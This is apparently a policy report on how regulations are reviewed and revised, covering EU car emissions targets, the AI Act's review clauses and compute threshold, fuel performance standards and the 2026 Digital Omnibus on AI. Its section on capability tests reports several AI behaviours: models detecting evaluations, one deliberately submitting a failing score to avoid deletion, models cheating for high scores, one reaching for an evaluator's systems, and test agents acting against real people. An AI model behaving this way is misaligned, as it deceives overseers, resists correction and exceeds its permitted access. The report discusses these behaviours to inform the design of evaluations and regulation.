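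Carmakers and several governments, including Germany's and Italy's, pressed for a looser rule, and the Commission brought the review forward. In December 2025 it proposed lowering the required 2035 cut from 100% to 90%. Carmakers would have to offset the other 10% with low-carbon steel made in the EU or with synthetic fuels and biofuels. Parliament and the Council must both agree before the 100% target changes.

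This arguably corrects an error. About one in six new cars sold in the EU in 2025 ran on batteries alone, fewer than carmakers had planned for, and some countries still had few public chargers. If buyers keep old petrol cars longer because they can't afford or charge an electric one, the rule will cut emissions less than lawmakers expected.

But nothing suggests that emissions would be lower without the EU's 2035 rule, so it isn't counterproductive. The evidence available ten years ahead was also weak, and carmakers influence it, since sales depend partly on which electric models they offer and at what price. Lawmakers had already eased the 2025 target by letting companies average their emissions over three years. When California loosened its first electric car quotas in 1996, it could cite an expert panel's finding that batteries would not be ready. The EU had no comparable test for deciding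 whether 2035 was too early.

The review therefore looks more like a chance to weaken the target than a correction of a mistake. Lawmakers may legitimately decide that a target costs too much, but companies that built battery factories and charging networks for a 100% target would lose part of their expected market, while biofuel producers would gain new demand. A better clause would have named the relevant measures, such as battery prices and the number of chargers, and the values at which lawmakers would reconsider the date.

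### Planned adaptation

In 2010 the policy scholars Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen used the term "planned adaptation" for rules made with a commitment to re-examine them later and an organised effort to produce new evidence for the review. They surveyed American environmental, health and safety programmes and found few that had both.

American air quality standards come close. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review them every five years with advice from an independent committee of scientists. After EPA set its first standard for fine particles in 1997, Congress paid for a large research programme on their health effects, so later reviews had new studies to draw on. EPA lowered the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024. The gaps were much longer than five years because EPA often misses its deadlines. But states and campaign groups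 can sue when it does, and a court order forced the 2012 decision.

Planned adaptation mainly strengthens the data link, and lawsuits help at the decision link. Planned adaptation can't settle how much cost a cleaner result is worth, so even a well-designed review can end in a political fight.

### Reviews in eight EU digital laws

In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel (2025) scored eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, on how well they provide for their own revision. The 14 criteria cover how regulators monitor a law's effects, what prompts a revision, how the revision happens and which bodies learn from experience.

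Most of the eight laws have review dates, typically every three to five years, and about three-quarters require some collection of data on their effects. But only the AI Act and the Chips Act, which supports semiconductor production, define indicators for judging how well the law is working. Only the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires real-time monitoring, and only for the largest platforms. Under all eight laws, only the Commission can initiate a revision.

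Schrepel would let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups start a review once a set threshold is crossed. This would help when the Commission is reluctant to act, as EPA was with the reset. It would not address vetoes, however, and companies could face one review after another. Requiring new evidence for each request would limit that problem.

The scores reflect what the laws contain, not whether anyone has used those provisions. Judged on its text alone, the American reset would have scored very well. The AI Act's credit for indicators also seems generous, since the Act requires the Commission's AI Office to develop a method for assessing risk but sets no threshold that would oblige anyone to change a rule.

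Schrepel also misreads the AI Act in two places. He writes that the Commission can add high-risk uses to the list but not remove them. Article 7(3) lets it remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that overall protection doesn't fall. He also writes that the Commission "may" propose amendments in response to new technology, when the text is "shall, if necessary". The second error matters less because the Commission decides what is necessary.

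### What the AI Act lets the Commission review and change

The Act's review clause, *Article 112*, sets several timetables. Delegated acts can change only some of the rules under review.

| Deadline | What the Commission must review | How the rule can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every year | High-risk uses and banned practices | Delegated act for uses in existing areas, new law for bans |
| August 2028, then every four years | New high-risk areas, transparency duties, supervision | New law |
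| August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether to create an EU agency | New law |
| August 2031 | Enforcement | New law |
| "When necessary" | The compute threshold for models with systemic risk | Delegated act |

The yearly review started late. The Act took effect in August 2024, but the Commission sent its first report to the Council in May 2026, according to the cover note to the European Commission's *Rapport adopté en application de l'article 112, paragraphe 1* (2026). Less than two months later, lawmakers banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. Visible harm probably did more than the yearly review to bring about the ban. The amendment was already before lawmakers in January, before the Commission sent its report. The preamble to the amendment, the European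 Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), stresses how widely people were using such systems, though it also mentions the duty to keep the bans under review.

The amendment did not change the review dates or the Commission's powers over the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold. It also gave the Commission three new delegated powers. Two are under the AI Act and let it limit requirements that duplicate other EU product law and update the categories of AI that certification bodies may assess. The third, under the EU's machinery regulation, lets it add matching requirements for AI to that law. Parliament or the Council can still block a delegated act under the AI Act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

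The same amendment postponed the duties on high-risk AI but kept the old review dates, so the reviews will have less evidence to draw on. Before its August 2028 report, the Commission will have eight months of experience with sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, instead of the two years originally planned. For AI in products such as lifts and toys, the duties start on the day the report is due. The 2029 review will have 20 months of evidence on sensitive uses and 12 on products, which may be enough to find practical problems but probably not to measure effects on safety or discrimination.

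The quality of the evidence is also in doubt. In *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) trace how evidence would have to pass from developers, who test their systems, through national authorities and advisory bodies to the Commission. They find that the Act creates many such channels without a clear technical basis for passing on information at scale. They propose technical sandboxes, which are standard test environments that measure properties such as accuracy, robustness and bias in the same way each time. Companies could use them for internal checks, official trials or assessments by outside bodies. Comparable results from hundreds of companies might justify changing the law, which one company's results rarely would.

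### Changing the compute threshold

The compute threshold shows how hard even a small delegated change can be. Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The Commission "shall" amend the threshold when developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art.

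This is formally a trigger for action, but its condition is too vague to oblige the Commission to do anything specific. It is even unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Suppose developers need half as much computation each year to reach a given capability. After three years, 1.25 × 10^24 operations will achieve what 10^25 did at the start. The threshold would have to fall to that lower figure if lawmakers want to regulate every model with that capability, but it would probably have to rise if they want to regulate only the leading models, because leading developers keep using more computation.

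The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update by April 2026, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The Commission can update the threshold without new legislation, so slow lawmaking doesn't explain the delay.

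As a partial safeguard, the Act lets the Commission classify an individual model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the computation threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This helps with a dangerous model that needed little computation, but it doesn't correct the threshold for other models.

### Automatic triggers for AI duties

Some proposals would leave less to a regulator's judgement. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests an "automatability trigger", under which certain duties would begin only once AI can do most of the work of complying with them. AI systems could run safety tests, watch for incidents and file reports, so a duty that is too expensive for a small company today may soon be cheap.

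Its example is a law against exporting, without permission, the weights of certain AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. The law would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computation to train and that either raise an untrained person's chance of making a pathogen by 50% or halve the cost. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test:

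- wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- is available to every company on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model;
- gives a summary that people can easily check.

The proposal has the advantage of limiting the cost for every company, whereas a compute threshold only tries to confine the cost to rich ones. It also gives software companies a reason to develop the test. The paper acknowledges that the danger might arrive before the test is developed, that regulators would struggle to measure the savings, and that AI can't reduce some costs, such as the cost of a compulsory six-month wait before release.

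The accuracy condition may be harder to meet than it looks. To be 95% sure that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, evaluators would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and catch every one. That many may never exist. Evaluators could make variants of a few dangerous models, but because variants resemble one another, catching them all would be weaker evidence that the test would catch a new model. A trigger that sounds sensible could therefore keep a law from ever taking effect.

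If dangerous models were rare, a test that met the condition would still be wrong about many of the models it flagged. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 models were dangerous, it could flag about 10 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones. The readable summary would therefore be essential, as would people with the time and skill to check it.

Companies could also manipulate the trigger. The developers best able to build the test might be the ones the law would regulate, and they could delay it or charge $11,000 for it. Other indicators have similar weaknesses. If stricter rules begin after a certain number of reported incidents, companies have a reason to report fewer. If duties begin at a certain amount of computation, a developer can stop just below it. And if the trigger requires a finding by the Secretary, an official who dislikes the law could never make one.

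A latest starting date would solve much of this. The duty would begin when the test is ready or on a fixed date, whichever comes first, so nobody could block it by holding back the test. In 2025, the Commission proposed something similar for high-risk AI, with duties that would start once technical standards and other support were ready, or on a final date at the latest. Parliament and the Council kept only fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but don't depend on whether the standards are ready.

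A trigger could also end a duty to use a named technique, such as a particular watermark. The duty could end automatically once independent testers find, in two tests a year apart, that people can remove the watermark from more than a set share of images.

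## Performance standards in place of named technologies

Lawmakers could require that a set share of AI-generated images stay identifiable after ordinary editing, and let companies choose the method. Companies could then replace a failed watermark without a new law or a provision that triggers the change.

The general argument for performance standards has three premises:

1. The government knows what result it wants better than it knows how to achieve it.
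2. Officials can measure the result.
3. Companies that are free to choose will find cheaper ways to achieve it.

If all three are true, the law should specify the result and leave the means open. But the legal scholar Cary Coglianese warns in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) that the case for performance standards is still mostly theoretical, because researchers know little about how they work in practice.

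### Where the argument breaks down

Regulators may write a standard that covers only part of their goal, which Coglianese calls tunnel vision. American officials once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults struggled with them too and left them open, which put children at more risk. Airbag tests at first used only dummies the size of an average man, and airbags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults. Officials took years to fix both tests. A biofuel rule that counts emissions from farms and refineries but not from cleared forest has the same fault.

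Measurement can fail because companies cheat. Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, using software that detected official tests and cut emissions only during them. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, advises agencies to consider large penalties where fraud is likely. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the fine must be more than ten times what the company gains to make cheating unprofitable on average.

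Companies look for the cheapest way to pass the test, which may protect the public less well than regulators intended. The political scientist May (2004) points out in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* that large companies may also be better than small ones at developing alternatives.

When officials can neither name the right technology nor measure the result, they can require companies to plan for the risk. Coglianese and Lazer analyse this kind of procedural duty in *Management-Based Regulation*. Since 1997, for example, American meat plants have had to identify and monitor the points where contamination could occur. Inspectors also test for Salmonella against an enforceable limit, but May found that the criteria for E. coli were non-binding, because scientists lacked the data to set a limit. A plan did not guarantee safe meat. One plant had repeated problems from January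 2001, but inspectors did not act, and in the summer of 2002 its owner recalled 19 million pounds of beef.

### California's fuel standard

California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard is a performance standard that does count land clearing. Each year the state sets a benchmark for emissions per unit of energy. Suppliers earn credits for fuel below the benchmark and incur deficits for fuel above it, which they must cancel with credits. The formula in the current rules, from CARB (2025), comes to this for liquid fuels:

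**credits = (benchmark − fuel's emissions) × energy supplied ÷ 1,000,000**

Emissions are in g/MJ and energy is in megajoules, so one credit represents a tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

The state's *Carbon Intensity Lookup Table for Gasoline and Fuels that Substitute for Gasoline* (2012) shows how much the land-use value mattered in the early years. It added 30 g/MJ for land use to the carbon intensity of all corn ethanol. Average Midwestern ethanol had direct emissions of 69.40 g/MJ, and the 2013 benchmark was 97.96 g/MJ. A million gallons of ethanol hold 81.51 million megajoules, so without the land-use value they would have earned (97.96 − 69.40) × 81.51 = 2,328 credits.

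| Fuel | Direct emissions, g/MJ | Credits without land use | Emissions with land use, g/MJ | Credits with land use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midwestern ethanol | 69.40 | 2,328 | 99.40 | –117 |
| Californian ethanol | 50.70 | 3,852 | 80.70 | 1,407 |
| Petrol (same energy) | 99.18 | –99 | 99.18 | –99 |

With land-use change counted, Midwestern ethanol goes from 30% cleaner than petrol to very slightly dirtier. Californian ethanol from a mill that sells its animal feed wet, which saves the energy of drying it, is still clearly cleaner than petrol. A supplier who switched from the Midwestern to the Californian ethanol would gain about 1,500 credits per million gallons. A mandate for a volume of ethanol would not reward that switch, so the standard is better than a mandate even if the land-use value is wrong.

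But the value strongly affects how many credits a fuel earns. California lowered it to 19.8 in 2015. At that value, the Midwestern ethanol in the table would have earned 714 credits instead of incurring 117 deficits, even if farms and refineries had changed nothing. Interest groups therefore fight over the number. Growth Energy (2025) calls the current value "long-outdated" and wants a lower one, while Breakthrough Journal objects that the state took its estimates from a model originally built to analyse trade.

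The 19.8 value for corn ethanol also matters more as the standard tightens. The benchmark for petrol substitutes falls from 75.16 in 2026 to 18.83 in 2042. If the value hasn't changed by then, corn ethanol will incur deficits even if growing and refining it cause no emissions.

From 2027 the standard will include an automatic trigger. If suppliers' stored credits exceed three times an average quarter's deficits, and they have earned more credits than deficits over the past year, all later benchmarks will take effect a year earlier. This corrects a target that is too easy, but it can't correct a faulty land-use value. If the value for a crop is too low, suppliers will earn too many credits from it, and the trigger will tighten the target without changing how the formula ranks fuel from that crop against other fuels.

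California denies credits to all palm fuel instead of applying the formula to it. The state treats the fuel as if it had the same emissions as fossil diesel, no matter how clean the mill is. This in effect adds a rule about a named feedstock to the state's performance standard.

### The EU's intensity targets

EU countries can now choose a 14.5% cut in the greenhouse gas intensity of transport energy by 2030 instead of a target for the renewable share. The intensity target gives suppliers a reason to prefer cleaner fuels, but the EU's formula for emissions savings leaves out indirect land-use change (ILUC). For diesel made by treating vegetable oil with hydrogen, Annex V of the 2018 Renewable Energy Directive gives typical savings of 51% for rapeseed and 53% for palm from a mill that captures methane. On these figures alone, the intensity target would slightly favour the palm diesel, so the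 EU has to restrict palm with a separate cap and phase-out.

Suppose a supplier replaces 7% of its fossil diesel with rapeseed diesel. That is the largest share of crop fuel that any country may count. The effect on the supplier's emissions depends on which land-use estimate from the earlier comparison is right.

| Land-use estimate | Change in the supplier's emissions |
| --- | --- |
| None (EU formula) | –3.6% |
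| California | –2.5% |
| MIRAGE | +0.4% |
| GLOBIOM | +1.3% |

The supplier is officially a quarter of the way to the 14.5% target, but its emissions have risen in both European models. A performance standard can therefore repeat a mandate's error through the metric it uses, and the error may be harder to notice because a figure in grams looks like a measurement.

Correcting a metric is technically simpler than dismantling a mandate because lawmakers only need to add a term to the formula, but it may be no easier politically. National governments, for example, refused to count indirect land-use change (ILUC) under the Fuel Quality Directive. For ships, the EU ruled out crop fuels altogether, so there too it resorted to naming a feedstock.

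### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Unlike indirect land clearing, which nobody can measure, rot in a house is easy to recognise, but New Zealand still found its rotten houses too late. Until the early 1990s, its building code prescribed materials and methods. A new code, in force from January 1993, stated how a building had to perform. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the aim was to encourage innovation and make building more efficient.

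Builders in New Zealand began building Mediterranean-style houses with a seamless outer skin, untreated timber frames and no drainage gap behind the skin. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, explain that the industry adopted these features separately and for different reasons. Each removed one of the defences that had kept older houses dry. In the country's wet climate, water got in and the frames rotted.

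The first signs appeared in the mid-1990s, but the problem became a national scandal only in 2002. By a later estimate, it affected 22,000 to 89,000 homes and created a liability of NZ$11.3 billion. Many of the builders had gone out of business by then, so local councils bore most of the cost and the national government subsidised repairs. In 2004 lawmakers made the rules more prescriptive again.

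May doesn't blame performance standards as such. Similar cladding leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes, but Vancouver suspended its use until Canada had updated its code. In New Zealand, few people were in a position to stop the cladding's use. The law required no inspections during construction. Developers could choose the most lenient approver, and councils had to accept approvals from private certifiers, many of them poorly trained. Neither councils nor certifiers could judge how a new cladding system would perform.

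It isn't certain that the new code did more harm than good. Layton adjusted the liability estimate for a cost-benefit comparison and put the net cost at about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 values. A productivity gain of 1.8% a year from the code would have offset that. Zuccollo and Hensen argue that even a beneficial law won't last if it has no plan for large losses that fall on a few people, because those people will press politicians to change it.

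In *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, Mumford (2010) thinks returning to the old institutions would stifle innovation. Mumford wants new ones that can pool knowledge and decide whether to allow a technology when nobody can measure its performance in advance. AI regulators face much the same decision when a developer wants to release a new model.

### What an AI rule can refer to

An AI rule can depend on how much computation a developer uses to train a model, on what the model can do in tests, or on the harm it does in use.

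| Basis of the rule | When officials can know it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Before training starts | Cheap to calculate | Only loosely related to danger |
| Measured capability | After training, before release | Closer to the danger | Tests can miss abilities |
| Harm in use | After release | It is what the law aims to prevent | May come too late to correct |

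A compute threshold determines which developers have duties. It isn't a performance standard, because reducing computation isn't a goal in itself. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California's frontier AI law of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26. California adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) × the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model learns from. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each one. By this rule, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then built R1 on top of V3, and in January 2025 R1 came close to OpenAI's leading public model in mathematics and coding. Ojanen (2025), in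 *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, cites R1 as a reason the EU needs to be able to change its criteria.

Besides better algorithms, two other methods can make a model more capable than its training computation suggests. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, so the small model acquires abilities that came from someone else's computation. A model can also give better answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that extra computation. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker expects current thresholds to fail to reduce risk for reasons like these.

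Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a narrower use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is a crude proxy but recommend it as a first filter, since developers can estimate it before training and officials can then look more closely at the few models above the threshold. Such a filter should have a low threshold, because closer review will clear a harmless model above it, but a dangerous model below it may never be reviewed. A high threshold makes more sense when crossing it automatically brings expensive duties. The EU's threshold combines the two approaches, because its duties apply by default but a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

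Rules based on the harm a technology causes in use work best when the harm is frequent and can still be put right. American regulators have long treated it as a warning sign when an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of another group's rate. The same measure could apply to hiring software, whatever method the software uses, but it needs a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 20% and 16%, an auditor needs roughly 1,450 applicants in each group, more than many employers have. For a model that helps someone make a pathogen, a rule based on harm would come too late, which is why lawmakers are interested in testing capabilities before release.

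### Capability tests in 2026

A test is poor evidence if the model detects it and behaves differently, as Volkswagen's cars did. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy research group IAPS, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. More recently, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how it behaves, in 96% of cases.

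A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. But IAPS also describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they know they are being tested.

Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested in 80% of runs and hides a dangerous ability in all of them. If the test reveals the ability in 90% of the remaining runs, a single run reveals it only 18% of the time. Ten independent runs would reveal it at least once 86% of the time, but runs of similar tests are not independent, since a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others. A rule should therefore require varied tests, not just many of them. A high score is a fairly good reason to impose duties,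 but the rule should require stronger evidence than a low score before lifting them.

High scores can mislead too, because models sometimes cheat to get them. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, since its monitor may miss some cases. A setup error made one cybersecurity test unsolvable, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

Testing can also be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest tests of this kind. It was ready to resume most testing by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a law had required those tests before release, the pause would have either delayed new models or forced officials to waive the rule.

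Legislators also have no settled test to write into law. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes best practice that could later inform formal standards, and reports that AI progress has outpaced several current practices for managing risk. Some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are also weakening faster than expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the institute's December findings. A capability threshold in a statute should therefore describe the dangerous ability and leave the choice of tests to a body that can change them quickly.

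### Technology neutrality in the AI Act

The EU presents the AI Act as technology-neutral, meaning that it regulates what AI does without singling out particular techniques. This principle worked fairly well in the EU's 2002 telecommunications law, which coped with large changes in networks. The AI Act applies it through a broad definition of AI and duties that mostly depend on how people use a system. Industry groups and national governments wanted a narrower definition based on machine learning, partly for legal certainty, while civil society groups wanted a broad one so that harmful systems could not escape the law.

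The Commission's 2021 draft regulated specific uses, so it had no good way to deal with general-purpose models, which have no single use. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lawmakers added separate rules for these models, including the compute threshold. France, Germany and Italy initially objected that the Act should regulate applications "and not the technology as such". Ojanen concludes that this departure from neutrality made the Act more durable, because without it the law would have been badly out of date. That argument is convincing for the rules on general-purpose models as a category, but less convincing for the 10^25 figure, which may be among the first parts of the Act to become obsolete.

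Neutral wording makes it clearer whether a company is covered, but less clear what it must do to comply. A company that sells hiring software knows the Act covers it whichever algorithm it uses, but the Act doesn't specify how accurate the software has to be. With the compute threshold, a developer can calculate in advance whether it is covered, but can't know how long the number will last. Numerical rules can also be unclear. CARB's *Addendum to the Final Statement of Reasons* (2025) records that California's lawyers rejected the first version of the state's latest fuel standard amendments because 26 provisions were unclear.

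Someone also has to turn technology-neutral wording into detailed requirements. Under the AI Act, much of this work falls to standards bodies in which industry has strong influence, and Ojanen objects that these bodies make political choices about acceptable risk without democratic debate. Ojanen also cites the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who sees an advantage in laws that name a technology, because they go out of date and this prompts parliaments to revisit them. But lawmakers can't rely on this, as the long-outdated American volume requirements for cellulosic fuel showed.

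## AI rules that have already been postponed, rewritten or withdrawn

Governments have already corrected AI rules while drafting them, just before they were due to apply, and after companies had begun to comply.

### The redesign of the AI Act

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 classified an AI system by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and documentation. This test does not work for a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The model can write poems and computer code, and a recruiter can ask it to rank applicants even if OpenAI never offered it for that.

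National governments had noticed the gap earlier. The negotiating position they adopted six days after ChatGPT's release would have let the Commission decide later how the high-risk duties should apply to general-purpose systems. In June 2023 Parliament proposed duties for the models themselves, and that December the two sides agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Lawmakers kept the tiers based on use and added a second set of rules beside them, so Schrepel's claim in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* that the risk-based approach "collapsed" is too strong.

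Redesigning a draft is easier than amending a law in force. Only the Commission can formally propose a change to an EU law, but Parliament and the governments can rewrite any article of a proposal they are negotiating. In 2023 few companies had spent money on complying with the original draft, so lawmakers had almost nobody to compensate. Failure to agree would also have left the EU with no AI law, which gave France, Germany and Italy a reason to accept a chapter they disliked. Once a law is in force, failure to agree leaves the old text in place, so people who prefer it can hold out.

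The redesign took just over a year from ChatGPT's release, while the 2026 amendment took eight months from proposal to publication, probably because changing dates is simpler than designing new duties.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

That amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its main purpose was to delay the duties on high-risk systems, because the technical standards for them were not ready.

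A company that follows an official European standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume it meets the matching legal requirement. Without a standard, the company has to interpret the requirement itself and hope the regulator agrees. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also cites the late appointment of the national authorities responsible for enforcing the Act.

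In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli (2025), who worked on the Act for Parliament, points out that only the missing authorities were a legal obstacle, because standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways. National governments were therefore partly voting for relief from their own delay. Companies, however, complained mostly about the lack of standards and guidance, which 77.5% of the AI developers in one consultation named as their main difficulty, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

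The Commission estimated that the delay would save companies €68–204 million a year. It began with its older estimate that the high-risk duties would cost at most €100–500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification, and assumed that all of this would cost 34% more without standards:

**saving = 34% × (€100–500 million + €100 million) = €68–204 million a year**

The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. Of those asked, 20% expected costs to rise by over 80%, 13.33% expected a rise of 50–80%, 26.67% expected 20–50%, and the rest gave no figure. Averaging the midpoints of the ranges, with 80% for the top group, gives 34% only if every company that gave no figure is counted as expecting no increase. Leaving those companies out gives an average of 57% and a saving of €113–340 million.

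The survey also drew just 44 responses, and these percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered the question. The estimate therefore depends on what 9 or 18 companies guessed about their own costs.

The saving lasts only as long as the delay, and the calculation leaves out the value of protecting people from unfair hiring or credit systems in the meantime. The Commission acknowledged that the delay could postpone these benefits but judged this proportionate. It did no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the projected savings from the wider package "overly simplistic" and "one-sided".

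### How the amendment passed

The Commission put the new dates in the same proposal as its other changes to the Act. Caroli immediately warned that this was risky because the old duties would start on 2 August 2026 if negotiations ran late. A separate amendment covering only the dates might have passed in a couple of months.

| Date | Step | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the amendment | – |
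| 13 March 2026 | Governments agree on their position | – |
| 18 March 2026 | Parliament's committees agree on theirs | 101 to 9, 8 abstentions |
| 26 March 2026 | The full Parliament adopts its position | 569 to 45, 23 abstentions |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a deal | – |
| 2 June 2026 | Committees approve the deal | 93 to 4, 15 abstentions |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves it | 423 to 57, 174 abstentions |
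| 29 June 2026 | Council adopts it | – |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the regulation | – |

The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) dates the deal to 7 May, 12 weeks before that deadline. Until then, companies could not be sure which date they had to meet.

Parliament's support shrank between March and June, mainly because members on the right abstained. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), three groups to the right of the European People's Party accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. Of the 73 French members who voted, 57 abstained. One possible reason is that the deal gave companies less relief than Parliament's March position, which would have placed AI in all regulated products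 mainly under sector-specific laws.

### What the amendment changed

The law firm Cooley lists the old and new dates.

| Duty | Old date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content by systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
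| National test programmes ("sandboxes") for AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Cooley also lists a delay from 2026 to 2030 for high-risk systems that public authorities use, but the original Act already gave existing systems of this kind until August 2030. Other duties kept their dates. Since 2 August 2026, new systems have had to mark AI-generated content, and chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers that day.

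The delay has a lasting effect because of an exemption for older systems. A high-risk system is exempt from the duties if its provider put the first unit of that type and model on the market before the starting date, and stays exempt until the provider significantly changes its design. The original Act had this exemption too, but stand-alone systems now have 16 more months to qualify. A company that first sells a hiring system in October 2027 could keep selling it for years without doing the Act's risk assessment. Providers have a reason to launch early and put off redesigns, although AI products change so often that many may lose the exemption quickly.

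*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, traces where each change came from. Parliament and national governments rejected several of the Commission's proposals to loosen the Act.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of high-risk duties | 6 or 12 months after standards or other support are ready, with a latest date | Fixed dates |
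| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee a set level |
| Systems that a provider judges not to be high-risk despite their field | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
| Use of sensitive personal data to find bias | If necessary | If strictly necessary |
| Marking of content by older systems | From February 2027 | From December 2026 |
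| AI in machinery | Stays under the AI Act | Moves to machinery law, with matching requirements by August 2028 |
| AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Banned from December 2026 |

The dispute over registration involved very little money. The Commission calculated that ending it would save up to 1,485 companies about €100 each, or €148,500 a year across the EU. Critics of ending it wanted to keep registration because it lets regulators find companies that wrongly exempt themselves. The largest single saving in the Commission's estimate, up to €223 million a year, came from ending companies' AI literacy duty. Companies will probably save less than that because they keep a weaker version of the duty.

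The amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component". AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer puts that product in the high-risk tier, unless a failure of the AI would endanger people.

The new bans tighten the Act. A provider may not sell a system designed to make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without their consent, or one designed to make child sexual abuse material. It also may not sell a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards if users could foreseeably get such material from it repeatedly. The preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output, but providers can choose their methods, so this part works like a performance standard. Users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such material. The bans also cover systems already on sale.

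### The arguments over the delay

Supporters of the delay argue that a duty should not bind companies before they can find out what it requires. The Commission thought keeping the old date might have made the rules unworkable or extremely costly. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* quotes the two members who led the negotiations. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, stressed legal certainty and said the change preserved the Act's structure.

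*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) describes how businesses disagreed about how the delay should work. SMEunited, which represents small companies, wanted the duties to start only once standards and guidance were ready. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates and proposed the two that lawmakers adopted. Telecommunications companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place.

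Caroli objected that tying the duties' start dates to standards would reward companies for delaying the standards. This is a real danger, because industry helps to write them. But the Commission's proposal also set latest dates, and the duties would have applied by then however long the standards took. Lawmakers adopted those latest dates as fixed start dates, which removed any chance of an earlier start.

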